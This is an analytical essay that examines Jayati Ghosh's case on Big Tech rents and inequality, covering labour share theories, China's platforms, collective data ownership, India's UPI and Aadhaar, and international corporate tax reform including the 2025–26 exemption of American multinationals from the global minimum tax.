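Better evidence that concentration raises profits comes from the US. A 2017 study by Grullon and colleagues, which UNCTAD cites, found that three-quarters of American industries had become more concentrated over two decades. Companies in the industries where concentration rose most had higher profit margins, which came mainly from the gap between prices and operating costs and less from efficiency. This is more relevant to Ghosh's argument than the surplus figures, though it covers all industries and not only digital ones.

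### Do workers lose what the largest companies gain?

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay, with the rest going to owners as profit, interest and rent. Ghosh cites research showing that it has fallen in almost all capitalist economies over the past half century. The decline was well under way before Google and Facebook were founded, so these companies could not have started it, though they could have made it worse. Her chart comes from an IMF report of April 2017, so it doesn't cover the pandemic or the AI boom.

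The most relevant theory for digital companies is the "superstar firm" model developed by the economist David Autor and his colleagues. Suppose ordinary companies pay 70 cents in wages for each dollar of value they add, while a highly automated superstar pays 40 cents. If each kind produces half of an industry's output, labour's share is 55%. If the superstar grows until it produces 80%, labour's share falls to 46%, even though no company has cut anyone's wages. Autor and his colleagues found that the labour share fell more in industries where sales became more concentrated.

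Ghosh cites Autor and his colleagues' work on superstar companies in support of her argument, but they explain the rise of these companies mainly by technology. In UNCTAD's summary, superstar companies are more productive and benefit from economies of scale and network effects. Customers may gain when such a company grows, even as labour's share of income falls. Ghosh responds with work by Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon, who found that since 2000 market concentration in the United States has coincided with higher prices, lower investment and weaker productivity growth. If they are right, the superstars of the past two decades owe more to protection from competition than Autor's model suggests. Both accounts could be true of the same company, which might win its market with a better product and then keep competitors out.

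Several explanations for workers' falling share of income don't involve digital companies. Employers may have replaced workers with machines or moved production abroad. Ghosh also blames weaker unions and changes in labour law. The economist Matthew Rognlie argued in 2015 that the long-run increase in capital's share of income in large rich countries, after allowing for depreciation, came entirely from housing. Ghosh replies that governments can create a housing shortage too, by building too little or restricting what others build. This is a reasonable defence of her general theory of rent, but it doesn't support her case against Big Tech. If Rognlie's result holds, landlords and homeowners gained the income that workers lost in the decades he studied.

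The labour share can also miss some of the inequality that concerns Ghosh. She cites Dean Baker, an American economist who traces most of the upward redistribution in the US to four kinds of rent: patents and copyrights, finance, executive pay, and the protected incomes of doctors and other professionals. Much of the last two counts as labour income. When a platform gives its executives and engineers stock worth millions, the labour share may hold steady while the pay gap between them and its cleaners grows.

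A transfer from smaller companies is easier to trace. When Amazon raises the fees it charges sellers and they can't raise their own prices, money moves from many small businesses to Amazon. Its shareholders benefit, and since rich households own most shares, this probably widens inequality. How much depends on the size of the rent, who would have received the profits that sellers lose, and whether shoppers bear part of the cost. Neither of Ghosh's two main profit studies measures any of these, because both follow companies instead of households.

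### Countries that own platforms and countries that use them

Ghosh's chapter "Digital challenges for developing countries" appears in *Recover Better* (UN DESA, 2020), a collection of essays by members of the UN economic and social department's advisory board, published during the pandemic. According to The Borgen Project's *5 Takeaways from the Recover Better Publication*, the volume credits new technology with improving communication and medical care in developing countries. It also warns that the technology can threaten jobs in labour-intensive industries, leave people with poor access further behind, and endanger the privacy of medical data. The summary doesn't attribute these points to particular authors. The problems extend beyond monopoly, since a factory in a perfectly competitive market can also replace its workers with machines.

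Monopoly widens the gap between countries when people in one country pay a platform's rent to people in another. If a shopkeeper in Nairobi spends $100 a month on Facebook advertising that would cost $70 with stronger competition, about $30 a month leaves Kenya as rent. But if the advertising brings in $150 of extra income, the shopkeeper is still $50 better off than without it. So a platform can make a poor country richer while its owners abroad gain even more.

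Ownership of the largest digital platforms is concentrated in the US and China, which had about 90% of the market value of the top 70 around 2020, according to UNCTAD. Europe had 3.6%, Africa 1.3%, and Latin America and the Caribbean 0.2%. The US and China also accounted for 75% of public cloud computing. UNCTAD reported that four companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Microsoft) had 67% of the world's cloud infrastructure. It also reported that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft were the leading buyers of AI start-ups between 2016 and 2020.

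These figures predate the boom in generative AI, which has made computing capacity more valuable. An AI company in Lagos that can't afford its own data centre has to rent one, most likely from a foreign company. But market value and cloud capacity show who owns the digital economy, not how much economic rent its owners collect from abroad. Measuring that would require knowing what platforms earn in each country, what it costs to serve users there, and how much prices would fall with more competition.

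Some obstacles are domestic. When UNCTAD surveyed e-commerce businesses in 23 countries, most of them among the world's least developed, half complained about the cost of broadband, and nearly half said their government didn't treat e-commerce as a priority. Breaking up Amazon would solve neither problem. Incomes in China and India have also grown much faster than incomes in rich countries since the first big platforms appeared, so the gap with rich countries has narrowed for a very large part of the world's population, even if the platforms have slowed this down.

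### Why China fits awkwardly

Ghosh places China's large companies within the 2% of profits left for the rest of the world. Yet Alibaba and Tencent benefit from the same network effects and stores of data as their American counterparts, so they should also earn giant rents if giant platforms produce them. China still invests more than 40% of its GDP, about double the American rate. Ghosh concludes that high profits do not drive investment, and gives more weight to the Chinese state's ability to direct private companies.

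The 2% figure doesn't show what Alibaba or Tencent earned. It is a net figure for half the companies in the study, including Japanese manufacturers and Latin American conglomerates, so losses elsewhere could offset large gains at a Chinese platform. Economic profit also tends to be low when companies use a lot of capital. Suppose two companies each earn $12 million and capital costs 8%. The one that uses $100 million of capital has an economic profit of $4 million, while the one that uses $150 million has none. Ghosh treats China's heavy investment and low economic profit as separate facts, but the first partly accounts for the second.

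The figure is also out of date. McKinsey found that large companies in mainland China, excluding energy and materials, used to earn almost exactly their cost of capital. By 2020–2024 they earned 2.3 percentage points more than that, on nearly four times as much capital. Technology and media companies contributed $21 billion of the growth in annual economic profit, and consumer companies $47 billion. Profits and investment grew together among these companies, so recent Chinese experience gives less support to the idea that the two diverge.

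Ghosh can still argue that the Chinese state limits what its platforms keep and steers more money into production. But low company profits would not by themselves make China more equal. China invests over 40% of its output and also lends abroad, which leaves less than 60% for public services and household consumption. Chinese workers may therefore receive little of the money that companies don't keep as profit.

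## What would collective data, public infrastructure and taxation add?

Ghosh divides the remedies for inequality into predistribution and redistribution, and she wants both. Predistribution covers the rules that shape incomes before tax, such as patent terms, minimum wages and limits on platform fees. Redistribution covers the taxes and public spending that change incomes afterwards.

Suppose an app store collects $2 of rent on every sale. A cap on its fee could leave that $2 with developers or their customers, while a 25% tax on the rent would raise only 50 cents. But whoever sets the cap has to know the store's costs, and a cap that is too low could make the store worse. Mistakes about costs do less harm under a profit tax, because a company whose costs turn out to be high owes less tax.

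In her Heilbroner Lecture, reprinted by Janata Weekly, Ghosh gives little detail about her own predistribution measures. She calls for regulation of financial, labour and land markets, "democratization of knowledge", wider access to new technologies, and more recognition of traditional knowledge. She doesn't say which laws would democratise knowledge, though her criticism of patents and copyrights suggests she would start by weakening them. She grants that some will find these measures half-hearted because they leave capitalism in place, and she doubts that governments will adopt them without mass mobilisation.

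Ghosh's 2020 essay for the UN also concerned access to technology. According to UN DESA, the collection it appeared in promotes regulation to make digital technology create more jobs, particularly for lower-wage workers. Jakeem reported in *UN Publication Offers New Ideas for Sustainable COVID-19 Recovery* (2020) that the collection also recommends fairer access to digital advances. These proposals are probably Ghosh's, since she wrote the chapter on digital technology. Merit Janow, another member of the UN's advisory board, suggested at the launch that wider digital access would help governments deliver financial support, public services and education.

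Expanding digital access alone does little to reduce the rent that dominant platforms collect, because every new user also enlarges their networks. To change who gains from that growth, a government would have to change who controls the networks or the data.

### Four ways to hold data

If drivers individually owned the traffic records that a mapping company collects from their phones, each could sell their own record or refuse to. But one record is worth little when the company has thousands of others. If the map is worth $1 million with 10,000 drivers and $999,990 with one fewer, the company would pay any single driver at most $10. Paying every driver $10 would cost $100,000, a tenth of what the records are worth together. Drivers would also be selling information about other people, since a car's movements reveal where its passengers live and work.

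Under public ownership, the city would hold the records and bargain for everyone at once, which solves the price problem. But officials would also get a record of where everyone has been, which is a serious drawback.

A data commons is a shared resource governed by collective rules. An independent trust could let bus planners use the traffic records for free, charge mapping companies, and refuse police access without a warrant. *Creating a digital commons* (2020), from the British think tank IPPR, argues for this approach on the grounds that without democratic oversight the data economy would keep moving towards monopoly. The trust's weak point is that most drivers will never attend a meeting or vote for a trustee, so the organisations with the most to gain from the data may end up running the trust.

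With mandatory sharing, the company keeps its records but has to give rivals access, as Judge Mehta ordered Google to do with some of its search data. This helps competitors without paying drivers anything, and it can weaken privacy by giving more companies access to the records.

Ghosh did not choose between these arrangements in the lecture. In 2020 she complained that the companies hoard data, which suggests that it should be shared, but her worries about privacy and government surveillance are reasons to avoid both unrestricted sharing and state ownership. A commons independent of companies and government would address more of her concerns than the alternatives.

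Opening up data can also help the dominant technology companies. The economist Cecilia Rikap argues in her book *The Rulers* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate networks of start-ups, suppliers and research institutes without owning them. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) summarises the result as a "one-way flow of knowledge" to the three companies. If Indian hospitals published a million anonymised scans, a start-up in Pune might use them to build a product worth $1 million. A cloud company could use the same scans to train a much larger model, earn $50 million, and also rent computers to the start-up.

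The start-up still gains from the release, so this is a reason to set terms for using the scans rather than to withhold them. For example, researchers and small companies could use them for free while the largest users pay.

### The "Earth for All" dividend

Ghosh and five co-authors proposed similar charges on other resources in *Earth for All* (2022), a book from a Club of Rome project. They called the scheme a universal basic dividend. According to Earth4All's *The Alaska Permanent Fund*, companies that pollute the commons, extract natural resources or earn rents on financial assets would pay fees from their excess profits into a Citizen's Fund. The fund would pay every citizen the same amount. The model is Alaska, where a fund built on oil and mining revenue paid each resident $1,114 in 2021.

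That list of what companies would pay for does not include data. Earth4All's *UBD FAQ* mentions fees on carbon, financial transactions and intellectual property, which would apply to some software companies, and leaves the choice of resources open. A separate plan for a commons fund, published by Common Dreams (2018), does include a levy on the use of personal data, but that plan does not come from Ghosh's book.

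The FAQ also repeats a suggestion that the three fees could pay every American $5,000 a year. With about 330 million people, that would cost $1.65 trillion a year, roughly four times what the US government collected in corporate income tax in 2022. Fees that high would surely shrink the activities they fall on, so the money would be hard to raise year after year.

A dividend from data would probably be much smaller than Alaska's. If platforms in a country of 20 million people made $1 billion a year above a normal return, a 40% fee on that excess would raise $400 million, or $20 a person. Alaska's dividend was more than fifty times as large. The data dividend would give a family of four $80, which is 8% of a $1,000 income and less than 0.1% of a $100,000 income, so it would reduce inequality a little.

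Alaska can also count barrels of oil and look up their price, but a person's search history has no quoted market price. A flat fee per record would charge as much for a useless record as for a valuable one. Basing the fee on excess profit avoids having to price data, but the government then needs a benchmark for normal profit, which was the weak point in UNCTAD's estimates of surplus profit.

In *The long road to a social dividend*, a paper for the same project, Webster (2022) argues that such fees encourage more sustainable use of the commons. This makes sense for carbon, because a fee gives companies a reason to pollute less. But traffic data doesn't run out, so a fee that discourages a bus company from using it wastes something useful. Discouraging data collection makes more sense where collecting the data invades someone's privacy.

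A data dividend could weaken support for privacy. If a new privacy law halved the platforms' excess profits, the payment in the example would fall from $20 to $10, and both citizens and the finance ministry would have a reason to oppose the law. Webster wants the fund to operate at a distance from government, which would protect the money from politicians but wouldn't remove this incentive. Legislators would do better to decide what companies may collect before anyone depends on the revenue.

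### India's public rails

Digital public infrastructure means shared systems, such as identification, payments and data exchange, that an authority runs or governs for public use. Ghosh's statements on the subject are general. In 2020 she called for public control over digital companies, and in the lecture she listed cyberspace and formerly public amenities among the new forms of property that states have created for private owners. Neither statement sets out a plan for a public payment system or a public cloud. India has built enough digital public infrastructure to test the idea.

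India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which started in 2016, moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. The National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company owned by banks, runs it. Since 2020 the government has barred banks from charging merchants for ordinary UPI payments. A shopkeeper who would pay a card company 2 rupees on a 100-rupee sale can keep all 100 with UPI.

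Private companies still dominate the apps. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay handled more than four-fifths of UPI payments in 2024. In 2020 the payments corporation announced a 30% cap on each app's share of payments, but it then repeatedly postponed the deadline for existing apps.

The two apps have less power than that share suggests. A customer of a small bank's app can pay any PhonePe user, so the network effect belongs mostly to UPI, and people can switch apps without losing anyone they pay, whereas a user who leaves WhatsApp loses contact with those who stay. UPI therefore reduced one kind of private power, even though it left the app market concentrated. PhonePe and Google can still use their position to sell loans and insurance, and banks need taxpayer subsidies to cover some of the cost of free payments.

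Aadhaar, India's national identification system, is a less encouraging example. More than a billion people have an Aadhaar number, which is linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. Reliance Jio used the system to sign up phone customers within minutes, so public infrastructure helped build one of the private giants Ghosh worries about. In 2018 the Supreme Court restricted private companies' use of Aadhaar, though Parliament later allowed some voluntary uses.

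Some poor people have also lost their food rations under Aadhaar because scanners failed to read their fingerprints or officials had not linked their number. Aadhaar makes surveillance easier too, since one number can connect records from many agencies, and India's 2023 privacy law lets the central government exempt its own agencies.

Public systems may also run on servers owned by private companies. Rikap argued at a meeting in Geneva that anyone who wants to democratise technology has to take public infrastructure away from the monopoly cloud providers, according to *Im Orbit der Giganten* (2026) in the Swiss weekly WOZ. If a free payment system rents its servers from Amazon, some of the money that payment companies used to collect in fees goes to Amazon instead. But a public cloud costs far more to build than a payment network, and a poor country might get better value by making its software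 easy to move between providers.

### How profits leave a country

Ghosh has been much more specific about taxing multinationals. She co-chairs the Independent Commission for the Reform of International Corporate Taxation (ICRICT), whose members include the economists Joseph Stiglitz and José Antonio Ocampo.

Existing tax rules, which date from the 1920s, treat a multinational's subsidiaries as separate companies that trade with each other at "arm's length", meaning at the prices unrelated companies would pay. Suppose a platform's Indian subsidiary makes a $100 million profit before paying for its software, then pays $90 million to license that software from a sister company in a country with no corporate tax. India can tax only the remaining $10 million, so at a 25% rate it collects $2.5 million instead of $25 million.

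Officials can challenge the $90 million, but they need to know what an unrelated company would have paid. They can look up the price of a tonne of steel, but no unrelated company licenses Google's search algorithm, so both sides hire experts to argue over what the price would be. This makes the rules particularly weak for companies whose main assets are software and data.

ICRICT's alternative is unitary taxation, which treats the multinational as one company and divides its worldwide profit between countries by a formula. Suppose the platform makes $1 billion worldwide, and India has 12% of its sales and 8% of its employees. A formula that weights sales and employees equally gives India 10% of the profit, or $100 million, to tax. The licence fee no longer matters, because payments between subsidiaries don't change the worldwide profit.

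Countries would still argue over the formula. India has a large share of WhatsApp's users, but they bring in much less money than American users do. Counting users would give India more than counting sales, and counting employees would favour the US. Stiglitz and Ghosh suggest factors such as sales and employees. These are easier to verify than the value of data, but they may leave poor countries with a small share of the profit their users help create.

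ICRICT also wants a minimum corporate tax of at least 25%. Governments agreed on 15% in 2021, for multinationals with a turnover of €750 million or more. Stiglitz, Ocampo and Ghosh (2025), in *A tax victory for multinationals over people*, cite estimates that the 15% rate would have raised $155–192 billion a year and that 25% could raise more than $500 billion. Revenue would more than double because the higher minimum would also affect countries that tax profits at rates between 15% and 25%, such as 20%.

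### The American exemption

In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the minimum tax, and in January 2026 more than 145 countries accepted the change. The following month, in Social Europe's *Will Democracy Govern Capitalism — or Be Consumed by It?* (2026), Stiglitz and Ghosh called the decision a "free pass" for American energy, technology and drug companies.

Their main objection is to averaging profits across countries. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 30% and another $100 million in a haven with no tax. A 15% minimum applied country by country adds $15 million in the haven, for a total of $45 million. The same minimum applied to the combined $200 million adds nothing, because the $30 million the company already owes is exactly 15%. American rules average foreign profits, so havens remain useful to American companies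 while European competitors face the stricter country-by-country test.

The objection is sound, but "free pass" overstates the case. A country can still charge a top-up tax on profits that American companies book within its borders, but it gives up the right to collect the tax that a haven elsewhere has failed to charge. The exemption also has conditions, including a 15% minimum tax at home and a statutory rate of at least 20%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Global Tax Deal Sparks Fear US Law Will Be Tougher to Change* (2026). It did not cancel the extra tax that companies such as Mastercard and Amgen owed for 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026).

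More than 65 countries had begun applying the 2021 agreement by late 2025, according to Zaretsky's *A Minimum Global Tax Exemption*. The danger is that some will now drop their own top-up taxes. Under the original deal, a tax haven had little to gain from staying at zero because another country would collect the difference, but that no longer holds for American companies.

Stiglitz and Ghosh also argue that governments need not fear higher taxes, and point to the growth of Brazil, Spain and Colombia under progressive governments. They call this powerful evidence, but three chosen countries prove little, and many other things affected all three economies. Ocampo, who introduced the Colombian reforms they praise, is a fellow member of ICRICT.

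### Digital taxes and the threat of retaliation

While they waited for a global deal, some governments taxed the local revenue of digital companies. These taxes are simple because nobody has to trace profits through subsidiaries, but they can be unfair to companies with low profit margins. A company with $100 million in sales would owe $3 million under a 3% tax, which is 7.5% of its profit if it made $40 million and 60% if it made $5 million.

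Companies also pass on some of the cost of these taxes. Google has added surcharges to advertisers' bills in several countries that have them, and those advertisers may raise their own prices. A tax on profit is harder to pass on, since a company that already charges the most profitable price gains nothing by raising it. This favours Ghosh's preferred remedy, unitary taxation of profits, over the taxes that governments found easier to introduce.

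Retaliation is the bigger obstacle. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. India had abolished its levy on online advertising that April. Stiglitz and colleagues say both countries caved in. They urge other governments to stand together, noting that the US has less than 20% of global GDP. The share is that low only after adjusting for differences in living costs. At market exchange rates it is more than a quarter, and that measure is the better guide to how much exporters fear losing American customers.

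Countries failed to maintain a united position on the minimum tax. France, Germany and Italy accepted the exemption largely to avoid a worse trade war, according to The Progressive Post, and most of the world followed. Ghosh and Stiglitz now put their hopes in a UN tax convention. Negotiators aim to bring it to the General Assembly in 2027, along with a protocol on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones. The US has left the talks, but the other countries can still agree on a formula for dividing profits and tax the share it assigns to them, since few platforms would leave a market as large as India or the EU over a tax on profits. However, American companies could be taxed twice on the same profit, and the US government would have an excuse to impose tariffs.

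### The G20 committee's proposal

Ghosh also served on the expert committee on inequality, chaired by Stiglitz, that reported to the G20 in November 2025. The committee's main proposal was an International Panel on Inequality, modelled on the UN's climate panel. In a Jakarta Post article that month, *How the G20 can lead the fight against global inequality* (2025), Ghosh added that the very rich can sway public opinion through the media they control and tilt courts in their favour.

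The panel could help show which households receive the platform companies' profits, but it would have no power to tax the companies or regulate their data. To trace those profits, researchers would need to know what each multinational earns in each country and who ultimately owns its shares. Governments at the UN tax talks are already negotiating over the exchange of ownership information, so the panel's usefulness may depend partly on what they agree to disclose.
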